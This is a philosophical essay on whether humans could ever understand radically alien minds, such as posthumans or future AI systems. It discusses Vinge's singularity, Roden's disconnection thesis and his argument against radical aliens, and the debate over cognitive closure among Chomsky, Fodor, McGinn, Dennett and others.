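# Human cognitive essence and the understanding of future non-human minds

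## Human cognitive essence and understanding a mind

A human cognitive essence would be a set of cognitive capacities or limits that anything must have to be human. Philosophers appeal to such an essence, often without naming it, when they ask whether people could understand minds very unlike their own, such as those of much-altered descendants or future artificial systems. Some hold that people might never be able to understand such minds. Others think people could in principle understand any mind, because anything that thinks and acts must share certain basic conditions with us. Both views seem to require that something about human thought be fixed, which is itself disputed.

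In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the first view its modern setting. He expected technology to produce a mind more intelligent than any human, through computers, large networks, links between people and machines, or changes to human biology. Because designing minds is intellectual work, such a mind could design a better one, which could do the same, each step quicker than the last. The statistician I. J. Good had called this process an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Vinge wrote that the result would differ from our human past as radically as humans differ from "the lower animals", and that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

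Vinge called a mind that only ran a human-like process very fast "weakly" superhuman. To show that a stronger kind is conceivable, he imagined a dog's mind running at high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to a single human insight. Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, spelled out the comparison, writing that we could no more expect to understand the new minds than a rat could expect to understand justice, number theory or public transportation. On Roden's reading of the analogy, the rat fails because it lacks refined propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is a mental state whose content a sentence can state, such as the belief that Lima is in Peru.

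The comparison is weak evidence. We can say what the rat lacks, but nobody has identified the capacity that the new minds would have and humans lack. Vinge admitted that he could offer only analogies, and he suggested that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. The barrier he described therefore holds only as long as human minds stay as they are.

### Descendants who are no longer human

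David Roden, a philosopher then at the Open University, drew a more modest thesis from Vinge's forecast, which he called speculative posthumanism. It holds that descendants of present-day humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. The thesis does not depend on an intelligence explosion or a date. It does not require greater intelligence either, since a posthuman might lack some human capacities and have others for which we have no concept. It also differs from transhumanism, the ethical view that people ought to use technology to improve human capacities, because it claims only that posthumans are possible and leaves open whether their arrival would be good.

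In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) argues briefly that new forms of life could still appear, mainly because evolution has already produced them, humans included, and nothing marks our own period as the one in which such novelty stops. This argument adequately supports the possibility, but it doesn't show how different the new forms of life would be. A reader who accepts it may still reject everything Vinge wrote about minds we couldn't understand.

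Three further terms make the thesis precise. The Wide Human is Roden's name for the system of biological humans and the languages, institutions and machines that depend on them and that they depend on. A toothbrush belongs to this system because people make and use toothbrushes, which in turn help a little to keep people healthy. Likewise, a city stops working without its inhabitants, and the inhabitants could not do arithmetic on arbitrarily large numbers without written numerals and routines they were taught, such as long division.

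Wide descent is descent within or from this system by any technical route, not only by birth. Roden defines a wide human descendant as anything that results from a technically mediated process caused by some part of the Wide Human or by an earlier wide human descendant. Descent can therefore continue for any number of generations, including generations in which machines design machines. A warehouse robot qualifies because engineers and factories produced it. It also remains part of the Wide Human, because Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, considers a robot a "wide human" for as long as its existence depends on its human-related functions.

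Suppose that a later system of robots could power, repair and copy itself without human help, and pursued ends that no human had set. It would act outside the Wide Human, and Roden calls the event in which it became able to do so "disconnection". A posthuman is a being that has disconnected as a result of technical alteration, or a wide descendant of such a being. Only agents can disconnect, because otherwise a discarded mobile phone would count as posthuman, since it too no longer serves anyone.

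Roden's idea of disconnection is not sharply defined. In the 2013 essay he stresses independent functioning and replication, and he notes that the AI systems of the time fell short because people had to build, maintain and power them. In the 2018 article he puts more weight on purposes that humans have not set. A system could meet one condition and miss the other, for instance by pursuing its own ends on hardware that people keep running. Roden concedes in the later article that his thesis gives no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred. It does offer a way to describe ceasing to be human in terms of a being's relations to a system, while leaving its inner make-up open.

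### Essential traits and shared traits

The more familiar way to distinguish humans from non-humans is by essence. An essential property of a kind is one that no member of the kind can lack. If humans are essentially rational, then nothing can be human without being rational, and a person who lost all rationality through some technical process would no longer be human. Speaking English, by contrast, is an accidental property, one that many humans have but could have lacked. Believing in a human essence means believing that at least one interesting property is essential to humans.

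A trait can be universal among humans without being essential to them. Suppose that every human who has ever lived past infancy has had propositional attitudes. These attitudes would then be part of human nature in the weak sense, the stock of traits that most humans share for biological or cultural reasons. They would be essential only if a being without them could not be human. Roden thinks that the capacity for such attitudes may well separate humans from everything else on the planet without being part of any essence. It could work as a filter, much as incompatible sexual organs keep two animal species apart. He imagines people who adopt a rich shared medium of thought that has no sentences, and who gradually lose the habit of believing or wanting anything that a sentence could express. They might drop out of human society because they could no longer take part in it, and their departure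 could be explained without supposing that they lacked a human essence.

Philosophers also use "essence" in a sense that can easily be confused with the modal one in this debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* distinguishes the modal sense, which concerns what a thing could or could not lack, from a "whatness" sense, in which an essential property helps to answer the question of what a thing is. A property can be essential in the modal sense only. Socrates was necessarily such that two plus two equals four, but that does not help explain what he was. Something similar could hold for limits on thought. If the laws of physics prevent every possible brain or computer from storing infinitely many memories, that limit is necessary for humans but not distinctively human. Such a limit would not put any physically possible mind beyond us in particular,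 because every such mind would share it.

### Five senses of understanding

"Understanding a mind" can mean at least five things: predicting what it will do; interpreting it, or making sense of its behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and meanings; explaining its mechanism by showing which parts produce the behaviour and how; knowing what its experience is like from the inside; and being able to judge whether its life is a good one.

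Even in ordinary cases, we can have one of these kinds of understanding without another. In *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, Roden explains the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a thing has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing to it those it ought to have, given its nature and surroundings. An observer can treat a fly-catching frog in this way without knowing anything about its neurons. We can also predict what a creature will do when we can't determine exactly what it believes. Donald Davidson, another philosopher Roden discusses, gave the example of a dog that knows its master is home. The master is also the president of the bank, but Davidson saw no way to settle whether a creature without speech knows that the president of the bank is home. Anybody who knows the dog can still predict that it will run to the door.

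The octopus shows how far the five can separate in one animal. Its mechanism is open to study and very unlike ours. Carls-Diamante (2022), in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, reports that an octopus has about 500 million neurons, with 45 to 50 million in the central brain and some 350 million in the eight arms. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres link the brain, the optic lobes and the arms. Stimulating one region of the brain produced walking movements, another produced swimming, and a third changed the colour of the whole skin. Stimulating these motor centres never moved a single chosen arm. Work on severed arms helps to explain why. Their suckers still gripped what touched them for up to three hours after amputation, and a freshly severed arm pricked with a needle pulled away much as it would have on a living animal. The brain appears to select and start a movement, while the circuits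 in the arm contain the detailed instructions for it.

So scientists can explain much of how an octopus works, and can predict what a detached arm will do when touched. They can also interpret the whole animal up to a point. Octopuses that learn a visual task with one eye can later perform it with the other, though less accurately, so it is reasonable to attribute a memory of the task to the animal, not just a reflex to the eye. But it is as hard to say exactly what the octopus thinks it is looking at as it is to say exactly what the dog believes.

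Much less is known about the octopus's experience. Carls-Diamante raises the possibility that each arm has its own field of consciousness, in which case we would have to ask where in the animal experience occurs as well as what it is like. The suggestion rests partly on the assumption that the structure of an animal's consciousness follows that of its nervous system, which *Cephalopod Behavior*, a review of the research, identifies as the "isomorphism thesis". That assumption may be false, and Carls-Diamante acknowledges growing evidence that octopus consciousness is unified. Imagining oneself with eight arms does not help much either, because the imagined experience is still a human one, as it is when a person imagines hanging upside down in a loft like a bat. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* makes this point about both animals, drawing on Thomas Nagel's argument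 that we cannot know what it is like to be a bat.

Some of this uncertainty extends to judgements of value. An octopus that can no longer feed itself is badly off by almost any standard, and an observer can see that without access to its inner life. But whether the flinch of a severed arm matters morally depends on whether anything feels it.

Claims about future minds also need to be sorted by the sense of understanding they involve. A reviewer of Roden's later book *Posthuman Life*, writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, compares posthuman experience to that of Nagel's bat. If the comparison holds, it applies to experience, not to prediction or mechanism. One contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* used Vinge's own analogy with animals to argue that humans might anticipate some posthuman behaviour. Animals survive among us because they anticipate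 the few aspects of human behaviour that affect them, without understanding the rest. Vinge's text involves several of the five senses of understanding. He wrote that our models would fail, which is a claim about prediction. He also expected the new minds to merge and copy parts of themselves, and for that reason judged the new era "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". This is a claim about value, though he thought some notions of ethics would still apply.

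### In principle and in practice

Each kind of understanding can fail in practice or in principle. It fails in practice when present conditions prevent it, and in principle when no improvement in conditions could make it possible. Before anyone had stimulated an octopus brain or tested an isolated arm, the division of labour between brain and arm was unknown only in practice. Whether a human could ever know what, if anything, an octopus arm feels is harder to classify, and people who agree on all the anatomy may still disagree about it.

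Roden's abstract *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, which preceded the 2013 essay, applies the distinction to posthumans, arguing that they may be cut off from us in practice even if they are not inaccessible in principle. Roden adds that an argument might show that every mind is interpretable in principle by someone without showing that it is interpretable by us. The strongest claim of incomprehensibility therefore has to mention humans, since it concerns what he calls a radical alien, a being that no human could understand even under ideal conditions.

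Whether humans could understand the alien then depends largely on what the ideal conditions may include. More time, better instruments and patient teachers plainly qualify. An implant that let a person think in the alien's own format is a less certain case. If the person remained human, then a human would have understood the alien, but if the implant turned the person into something else, the alien might still be beyond human understanding even though that person understood it. Vinge's rewired dog raises the same difficulty, and resolving it requires some view of what a human must be like to remain human.

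Philosophers have used the idea of a human cognitive essence in three ways. First, if there were limits that no human could shed and remain human, some minds could be beyond our understanding. Roden attacks the supposition that there are such limits when he argues that there are no radical aliens. Second, fixed conditions on thought and action could guarantee that no mind is wholly beyond our understanding, provided that they bind every agent and not just humans. Roden calls the view that they do "bounded posthumanism". Third, an essence could let us describe posthumans before any exist. We would go through the list of essential human properties and describe each possible kind of posthuman by the property it had lost. Roden calls this procedure "apophatic", after the theologians who describe God only by what God is not.

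## The argument that only an essence could put a mind beyond us

Roden had an ethical reason for wanting to rule out radical aliens. If human technology might one day produce posthumans, people seem obliged to ask whether that would be good. They could not answer if posthumans were wholly incomprehensible, yet ignoring beings they had helped to create would be irresponsible. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden calls this double bind the "posthuman impasse".

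One way out would be to show that no posthuman could be permanently beyond human understanding, and Roden offers a short argument to that effect. He starts from the fact that people fail to understand many things that they might understand under ideal conditions. Posthumans whose motives baffled everyone who met them could still be among those things. A radical alien could not, and Roden thinks that anyone who believes in radical aliens must therefore believe in a human cognitive essence. In steps, the argument runs:

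1. A radical alien is a being that no human could understand under any conditions.
2. If there were such a being, the inability to understand it would be an essential property of humans.
3. Humans have no cognitive essence, and so no essential inabilities of this kind.
4. Therefore there are no radical aliens, and nothing is humanly uninterpretable in principle.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks that radical aliens are possible has to reject premise 2 or premise 3.

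Roden denies that humans have an essence because essences seem to play no part in scientific explanation. Biologists explain how species arose by natural selection, which acts on differences between particular organisms, and not by a form imposed on living matter from above. Roden adopts what the philosopher Manuel DeLanda calls a "flat ontology", in which everything that exists is an individual, though individuals differ enormously in size and duration. A species is then one large individual with organisms as its parts, and Roden thinks of the Wide Human in the same way. To be human is to belong to this larger individual, so humans need not all share any one trait. The argument against radical aliens depends on something like this view of species, though whether biology supports it is a separate question.

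The rest of Roden's position doesn't share that dependence. He says the disconnection thesis doesn't entail that there is no human essence, only that nobody needs to mention one. According to the review of *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his posthumanism is compatible with both essentialism and its denial. By 2018 Roden claimed only that if there is an essential human nature, nobody knows what it is. This weaker claim is a good reason not to define posthumans by what they lack, but it can't support premise 3, because an unknown essence might include an inability that nobody has identified.

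### The 2010 version

Roden had already made a similar argument, in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, against the barrier that Vinge described. He compared this barrier with the limit that the philosopher Immanuel Kant placed on human knowledge. Kant held that we know things only as they appear to us in space and time, never as they are in themselves. Anything we could represent to ourselves would for that reason not be a thing in itself. Similarly, on Vinge's account, any future we could anticipate would not be the future that follows the singularity.

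Roden objected that the claim of strong incommensurability, that human and posthuman thought have no common measure, presupposes a fixed set of cognitive forms belonging to a fixed human nature. He thought there was good reason to doubt that human thought has a fixed form. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles had argued that technology helped make human beings what they are, rather than merely expressing a nature they already had. The philosopher of mind Andy Clark had argued that thinking extends into tools, so that the marks a person makes on paper during a long calculation are part of the calculating. If they are right, what humans can think has already changed with their tools and could change again.

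In the 2010 version of the argument, Roden denied that human thought is fixed, on the evidence of how people and their tools have developed together. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, he denied that humans have an essence, on general grounds about what exists. The earlier denial is easier to accept, since hardly anyone doubts that writing and numerals changed what people could think, but it supports less. Human thought could change a great deal and still have a limit, just as children grow for years but none will ever be ten metres tall. To rule out radical aliens, Roden would have to show that every limit on human thought could be moved as far as necessary, which the history of tools can't show.

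His claim in 2010 was weaker. He allowed that humans may well share forms of thought that set them apart, such as the capacity to build complex thoughts by repeatedly applying the same rules to their own results. He also concluded that we cannot rule out very alien posthumans in advance. He thought his argument showed only that we cannot describe in advance how they would be alien.

### Limits that need no essence

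Premise 2 is that an inability to understand some being implies a human essence. Roden says that a human essence exists if there are necessary conditions for being human. If no possible human could understand a certain being, then failing to understand it is one of those conditions, so premise 2 is trivially true under this definition.

Premise 3 then rules out far too much. No possible human could name the largest whole number, because there isn't one. This inability is necessary, so it would count as part of a human essence, and nothing DeLanda or any biologist has written about species gives us a reason to doubt that humans have it. Their arguments concern essences in the "whatness" sense, which help to explain what a thing is. If we use "essence" in that sense throughout, premise 3 becomes plausible again, but premise 2 is no longer true by definition, because an inability could be necessary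 for humans without explaining what humans are. The argument seems convincing partly because "essence" changes its meaning between the two premises.

Some limits also hold for every actual human without being necessary. Presumably nobody can hold a thousand random digits in mind at once, as opposed to reciting them one by one from memory. This limit, if it is one, comes from the way human brains are built and the natural laws they obey. Yet if a child were born who could do it, her parents and doctors would think her an extraordinary human, not a member of some other kind. The limit could therefore be universal, and as firm as any fact about the human body, without being part of a human essence.

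An inability to understand some future mind might be like this. Roden could fairly answer that such a mind would not be a radical alien, because the definition includes "under any conditions" and a differently built human brain is a possible condition. That answer saves his argument but makes it less relevant. Vinge's forecast would matter even if only the humans who actually exist, with the brains they have, would fail to understand the new minds. He never claimed that every possible human would fail, and Roden's argument doesn't address the narrower claim. A similar limit on understanding a concept or theory would be cognitive closure, and it wouldn't require an essence either.

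Roden's 2011 abstract *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* contains a better reply. He argued that humans think as parts of wider systems that include their tools, and that these systems can in principle be connected to new cognitive technologies that make new thoughts possible. The only plausible necessary limits on human thought are therefore those that the most general natural laws, and the physical circumstances in which they operate, place on any physically possible cognitive technology. The structure of the brain would not be such a limit, because technology can supplement it. A physical ceiling on memory would be, but posthumans would share it.

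In this reply, Roden concedes that human thought has some necessary limits. *The Disconnection Thesis* seems to deny this outright, and it also suggests a stronger argument that doesn't mention essences. Every posthuman thought is enabled by some physical process. That process, or one with the same capacities, is therefore a physically possible cognitive technology, and a human could in principle be connected to it. So no posthuman thought is closed to humans under all conditions.

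This argument has its own weak points. It assumes that any such process could be joined to a human being, which is a stronger claim than that the process could exist. It also assumes that someone joined to the process would understand it, although people don't understand everything that goes on in their own brains. Critics are most likely to reject the third assumption, that the person would still be human afterwards.

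The abstract also shows how the argument changed Roden's position. In 2011 he used "disconnection thesis" to mean the possibility that humans could neither understand posthumans nor assess their lives by human values, and he presented the case against essences as an objection to it. He answered the objection by restating the thesis in terms of descendants who split off from the Wide Human. By the time he published the essay, the term referred to a claim about independence that no longer included incomprehensibility.

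### A thousand digits

The argument's strength depends on whose understanding is in question. For example, a future mind might make its decisions by comparing a thousand random digits in a single act of attention. To interpret one of its decisions, an observer would have to grasp the comparison and see why the result gave the mind a reason to act. If real minds are hard to understand, the reason is unlikely to be this simple, but the example lets us change one condition at a time.

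The first case is people who have only their brains. Saying that they cannot understand this mind means that no ordinary human brain can contain the comparison without help. That seems true, and Roden's argument gives no reason to doubt it. The inability does not depend on an essence, as the case of the imagined child shows, so denying that there is an essence doesn't remove it. Nor does the inability make the mind a radical alien, since people without pencil and paper are hardly in ideal conditions. The argument therefore doesn't show that unaided humans could understand every mind.

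If the same people have paper, computers and unlimited time, "cannot understand" means that no use of external tools would be enough. For the thousand digits, this is mostly false. An observer can print them out, work through the comparison step by step and predict the decision without error. Roden's emphasis on tools is well placed here, because the apparent limit on human thought applies only when people work without notation.

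We can be less sure that the observer also interprets the mind. She may be able to check every step without seeing what the comparison is for, as a student can verify each line of a long proof without seeing why the theorem is true. More practice or a good diagram might help. But we can learn little about other minds from her success with the digits, because digits are unusually easy to write down.

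One of Roden's own examples, a shared medium of thought without sentences, is much harder to write down. In the 2010 paper, Roden drew on the computer scientist Brian MacLennan to picture it as continuously varying images, possibly a form of virtual reality. Written language works because a reader can tell which letter a mark is meant to be, despite differences in handwriting. A continuous medium would have no alphabet, and even the smallest difference between two images could be a difference in meaning. Any transcription, however detailed, would leave something out. Roden suggests that the thoughts of people who used such a medium might not translate readily into symbols.

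This is the best case for a mind that we could not understand even with external tools, but it isn't conclusive. Brains and machines are noisy, so the users of the medium probably could not register infinitely small differences. If they relied on coarser distinctions, an observer could in principle record those. Even a transcription that lost some of the meaning might be good enough for interpretation, since translations between human languages also lose something. Roden's argument therefore shows that humans with tools need not be bound by a limit on unaided thought, but not that tools can overcome every such limit.

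The last case is technically altered descendants, such as a woman with an implant that lets her hold a thousand digits in mind and so follow the future mind's comparisons easily. If "cannot understand" means that no descendant of humans, however altered, could understand the mind, the claim is almost certainly false. Posthumans are wide human descendants, so as long as they understand one another, some descendant of humans understands them. Roden's conclusion is secure in this case but of little interest, because it would hold even if everyone now alive and all their unaltered children found posthumans completely baffling.

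The conclusion is interesting only if the woman with the implant still counts as one of us. A critic can deny this, and Roden comes close to doing so himself. In 2010 he wrote that judging the nature or value of the posthuman requires us to be already "becoming just a little posthuman".

But the critic needs a standard for deciding who is human. If the standard is a list of essential capacities, the critic has assumed what Roden denies. By Roden's standard, the woman is human as long as she depends on the Wide Human and contributes to it. She goes to work, sees her friends and pays for her groceries, so the implant has not made her posthuman. The argument therefore succeeds in her case. A human understands the mind, so the inability that seemed to belong to humans as such belonged only to humans without the implant.

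The same standard also creates a difficulty for Roden. Suppose that the change needed to understand some other mind always took people out of human society, because nobody could keep the old way of thinking alongside the new one. Then no one could understand that mind and remain human, for reasons unrelated to a cognitive essence. Similarly, in a sport that bars paid players from amateur status, no one can accept pay and remain an amateur, though nothing in any athlete's constitution prevents her from accepting it. So a radical alien could exist even if being human were just a matter of belonging to a system, which is a counterexample to premise 2 in Roden's own terms.

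Roden's best response is that people might not have to choose. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, he writes that disconnection could come by degrees, and that the technology that produced posthumans might also support "interfaces" between them and humans, such as thinkers who use both sentences and the new medium. Some of these people might keep only a vestigial ability to talk to the rest of us. If they existed, the supposed barrier would not separate all humans from posthumans.

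That could well happen, but it is a guess about technology, and it needn't hold for every posthuman. Intermediate cases also don't guarantee that those at either end would understand each other. In a chain of neighbouring dialects, people in each village may understand those in the next, while speakers from the two ends cannot understand each other. Interpreters could pass a message along, although every retelling might lose something. In the same way, unaltered humans might learn about the most alien posthumans only from intermediaries whose reports they could not check.

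### An undefined set and an empty one

The numbered argument ends with the claim that nothing is humanly uninterpretable in principle. Roden's own conclusion in *The Disconnection Thesis* is more cautious. He says there are no grounds for holding that posthumans would be uninterpretable, because the set of humanly uninterpretable things "is not defined". An undefined set is different from an empty one. The set of even prime numbers greater than two is empty, so every prime greater than two is odd. But if someone spoke of the set of cheerful prime numbers without saying what makes a number cheerful, it wouldn't follow that no prime number is cheerful.

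If the set of humanly uninterpretable things were empty, humans could in principle understand any posthuman, and the impasse would lose much of its force. If the set is undefined, we can't correctly say whether a posthuman belongs to it. Roden would then have shown that the believer in radical aliens has made no clear claim, but neither has someone who asserts that every mind is humanly interpretable, because that assertion depends on the same undefined set.

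Roden's later work makes the second result hard to avoid. In *On Reason and Spectral Machines* (2017), Roden argues that interpretability in principle is ill defined unless we have some conception of who or what is interpreting. The word "humanly" was supposed to supply that conception. But if there is no human essence, the word doesn't settle which brains, implants or training an ideal human interpreter may have, and the three cases above show that whether a mind is interpretable depends on each of these. A claim about all possible humans is therefore indefinite, though one about people with specified brains and tools is definite and may be true. syntheticzero's blog post *Dark Posthumanism* (2016) quotes a passage in which Roden accepts that there might be radical aliens after all.

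Even if the set were empty, that would not give anyone understanding in practice. Roden grants in *The Disconnection Thesis* that posthuman thought might be so powerful or so strangely formatted that no one could understand it without being altered to the same degree. An interface might be physically possible and yet never built, for instance because posthumans had no interest in one or appeared before anyone had worked out how to make it.

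Two novels that Roden mentions illustrate how this could happen. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, software agents run an economy that matches supply and demand too fast for anyone who thinks through personal consciousness to keep up. A person with time to study a transaction might understand it perfectly, but the market would have moved on by then. In Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, "applied theologians" study godlike posthumans from observatories at the edge of the galaxy and learn something about them, though at a great disadvantage. Neither story requires its posthumans to be incomprehensible in principle.

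Despite the argument against radical aliens, the posthuman impasse therefore remains a practical problem for anyone who wants to evaluate posthumans before producing or becoming them. People deciding whether to build a technology have to judge its possible results with the minds and instruments they have at the time, and a remote possibility of understanding those results would not help them decide. Roden accepts this and concludes that those who want to evaluate posthumans have an interest in producing them or becoming posthuman themselves.

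## Permanent limits on human thought

Roden's argument allows for a limit on human thought that is not an essence. The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks such a limit obviously exists. He divides unanswered questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which will always elude them.

Chomsky's usual example is a rat in a maze. In a published conversation with the linguist Andrea Moro, *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, he notes that rats can learn quite complicated mazes, but that nobody will ever train one to turn right at every prime number, because rats lack the concept of a prime and cannot be taught it. A mystery is therefore always a mystery for a particular kind of organism. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, adds that ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that humans can only sometimes match,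 and only with sophisticated instruments.

The example is based on a general claim about growth. The genes that enable a human embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. If an organism's genes ruled nothing out, it would have no definite form and would become whatever its surroundings made it. Chomsky expects the same of minds, so whatever enables people to devise quantum theory may also prevent them from devising something else.

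### From evolved brains to closed truths

Many writers have drawn a similar conclusion from evolution. The Conversation's *Human intelligence* describes the version that has persuaded some philosophers, in which brains evolved to solve practical problems of survival and reproduction, so there must be things that we will never understand. The inference has four parts:

1. Every evolved organ has limits that follow from its structure.
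2. The human mind depends on an evolved organ, the brain.
3. So the human mind has limits.
4. So there are truths that no human mind can grasp.

The step from 3 to 4 is the weak one, because a limit on an organ need not limit what people can achieve with it. Human hands can't lift ten tonnes, but they can build a crane that does. The mind's limits might likewise concern how fast it works or how much it holds at once. To establish 4, we need a reason to think some truths would stay beyond us however long people worked and whatever they built.

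Chomsky's claim that every ability brings an inability with it would explain why human thought has permanent limits, but Colin McGinn, the philosopher who has defended such limits at greatest length, doubts the claim. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he asks why being good at knowing some things should make a creature bad at knowing others. If knowledge always entailed ignorance, he points out, the idea of an all-knowing being would be a contradiction, and it isn't. He prefers an economic explanation, in which mental capacities use energy and evolution does not select for those that bring no benefit.

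Yet people know many things that never helped anyone survive, including quantum theory. McGinn explains this knowledge as a by-product of useful faculties, and he accepts that we have to consider possible exceptions case by case. This concession weakens the inference considerably. If useful faculties can produce quantum theory by accident, we can't infer their limits from the biological resources they require. The comparison with rats also gives little support, because a child who has never heard of prime numbers can learn what they are from a one-sentence definition, while a rat has no language in which anyone could define them.

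The premises also do not single out other minds. They allow that humans could be unable to understand some fact about the early universe but able to understand every fact about posthumans. Our ancestors presumably benefited from knowing what their neighbours wanted and believed, so minds may be among the things humans understand best. But this skill developed among humans and might mislead us about a mind with nothing like beliefs or desires. The inference therefore gives us some reason to expect difficulty understanding very alien minds, but little reason to think the difficulty would be permanent.

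### Fodor on bounded minds

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for limits without relying on evolution. In *Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) used "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that something internal to the human mind constrains the kinds of problems it can solve. He thought that any mind with a definite structure would be bounded in this way, since it must have some stock of concepts and some ways of combining them, and these could hardly suit every possible hypothesis equally well.

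Fodor's book is better known for the claim that the mind contains modules, specialised systems that each handle one kind of information. He kept that claim separate from boundedness, so later disputes about modules have limited bearing on boundedness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), substantially revised in 2025, reports that evolutionary psychologists now find modules in much more of the mind than Fodor did. But even a mind without modules would have some structure, and Fodor's argument would apply to it equally.

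How much the argument establishes depends on which kind of bound it concerns, and *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) distinguishes several. Fodor discussed the semantic kind, in which a mind lacks the concepts needed to express a hypothesis. Other bounds come from the forms of sentence a mind can use, its ways of thinking up hypotheses, and the physical means by which it works. These seem easier to overcome. A physicist who would never have thought of a theory may follow it at once when a colleague explains it, and people can write down a hypothesis that is too long to remember. If the only obstacle to understanding posthumans were that no human would think of the right theory, posthumans could explain it to us.

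So a permanent limit would most likely be semantic, and people can get around even semantic limits by deferring to experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still wonder whether the tree outside is an elm, because she can rely on botanists to say what elms are. Humans might defer to posthumans in the same way. They could then talk about matters that only posthumans understood, though perhaps with as little insight as someone who knows only that an elm is some kind of tree.

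### McGinn's case for closure

Chomsky and Fodor give general grounds for expecting limits. McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), tried to identify one. He introduced the term "cognitive closure", and defined a type of mind as closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. His example is a "Humean mind", named after the philosopher David Hume, who held that every idea is a copy of something a person has perceived. A mind that worked like this could never think about atoms. It might notice that heating a gas in a sealed container raises the pressure, and wonder why, but it could never state the explanation.

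McGinn argues that humans are in this position about consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains how brain activity produces experience. People might look for this property by introspection or by studying the brain, but he thinks both must fail. However closely we attend to a pain, introspection doesn't reveal how it depends on the brain. Observing the brain reveals things with shapes, sizes and positions, and no spatial property of that kind seems able to explain how the brain produces experience.

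Scientists can also infer what they can't observe. McGinn replies that they usually form concepts of unobservable things by analogy with observed ones, as when they think of molecules as very small objects. Even on a more liberal view of inference, he thinks, they postulate only what they need to explain their data. They need only other physical properties to explain physical events in the brain, so they will never arrive at the property that explains experience.

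This last step is doubtful, because McGinn considers introspection and observation separately. A neuroscientist who records a patient's brain activity while asking her what she feels has data of both kinds, and wants a theory of why they go together. McGinn can hardly object to combining them, since elsewhere in the paper he denies that people need a single faculty with access to both ends of a link to find it intelligible. He could still say that nobody can imagine such a theory. That may be true, but physicists eventually developed the theory of the electromagnetic field, which nobody in 1600 could have imagined.

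McGinn still holds that humans will never be able to understand the bond between mind and brain. In June 2026, he verified a summary of this view in Closer To Truth's *McGinn’s Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*.

Unlike the inference from evolution, McGinn's argument bears on other minds. He holds that people cannot form the concept of a kind of experience they have never had. A man born blind cannot grasp what it is to see red, and nobody can conceive of a bat's experience of echolocation. So even if humans could explain how their own brains produce experience, they could not do so "for bats and Martians". The argument covers what an alien's experience is like and why its brain produces that experience. It doesn't rule out predicting what the alien will do or working out what it wants. McGinn thinks that people are already good at explaining action by beliefs and desires, even though he regards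 these as more advanced products of evolution than consciousness.

### Questions with unreachable answers

Dennett replied to the defenders of closure with an argument about language. He used the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. One of its books must be the best account of consciousness that anyone could give in fewer than five hundred pages of short, grammatical English sentences. If people can in principle understand every sentence in it, Dennett asked, why could they not understand the book?

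One answer is that even the best book of this kind might not be good enough. No one could learn quantum mechanics from the best possible account written in words that a three-year-old knows. Dennett could respond that books can introduce and explain new terms, as physics textbooks do. His argument then depends on whether people could acquire every concept they need by building on concepts they already have. McGinn denies that they could in the case of consciousness, so the library argument doesn't settle the dispute.

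The philosopher Uriah Kriegel goes further and considers it a conceptual truth that nobody can formulate a problem without being able to formulate its solution. This is plausible if understanding a question means knowing what would count as an answer, as it does when someone asks which of five keys opens a door. It is less plausible for questions that ask why something happens. Farmers understood the question of why calves resemble their parents long before anybody had the concept of a gene. Their descendants acquired the concept, but understanding the question didn't guarantee that they could. The Humean mind puzzling over its heated gas seems to have a question that it could never answer. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, a reply to Kriegel, also defends the possibility of closure against his argument.

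An observer could ask why a posthuman did anything it did, and if Kriegel were right, she could then in principle formulate the answer. She might still be unable to ask about parts of its thought that never affected the behavior she saw. Rats don't wonder about prime numbers, and a human who lacked some posthuman concept might similarly not notice the lack.

### Representing a theory and finding it intuitive

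Another reply is that some true theories may always baffle us without being out of reach. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish two kinds of closure. Humans are representationally closed to some feature of the world if they can never produce the true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to the theory if they can never grasp it intuitively. Quantum theory allows a particle to be in two places at once, and perhaps no one will ever find this intuitive. Physicists can still use Schrödinger's equation to describe how such particles behave, so if the theory is true, they have represented a part of nature that they can't picture.

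Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of inferring representational closure from psychological closure. The charge is fair for his treatment of observation. When he says that no spatial property would satisfyingly explain consciousness, he describes what people find intelligible, and a true theory might be unsatisfying. His point about inference is different because it concerns which concepts scientists could form at all. Vlerick and Boudry admit that they have not shown the human mind to be open to everything. They also hold their opponents to a very high standard by requiring them to show that all possible future science must fail.

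Much of the dispute is about what to call understanding, as the history of gravity shows. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another with nothing in between, and he searched for the rest of his life for a way to avoid the absurdity. Physicists eventually stopped worrying about it. Chomsky thinks they gave up trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories of it, so he counts the episode as evidence that there are mysteries for humans. Vlerick and Boudry argue that science advanced because it stopped relying on common sense.

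With other minds, the distinction matters more for some kinds of understanding than for others. An engineer who had a correct theory of a posthuman's mechanism could predict what it would do, even if the theory seemed bizarre to her. Like the observer of the mind that compared a thousand digits, she might still not see why it had a reason to act. She would then lack more than a feeling of familiarity, because she would have to go back to the theory to tell what else the posthuman would count as a good reason.

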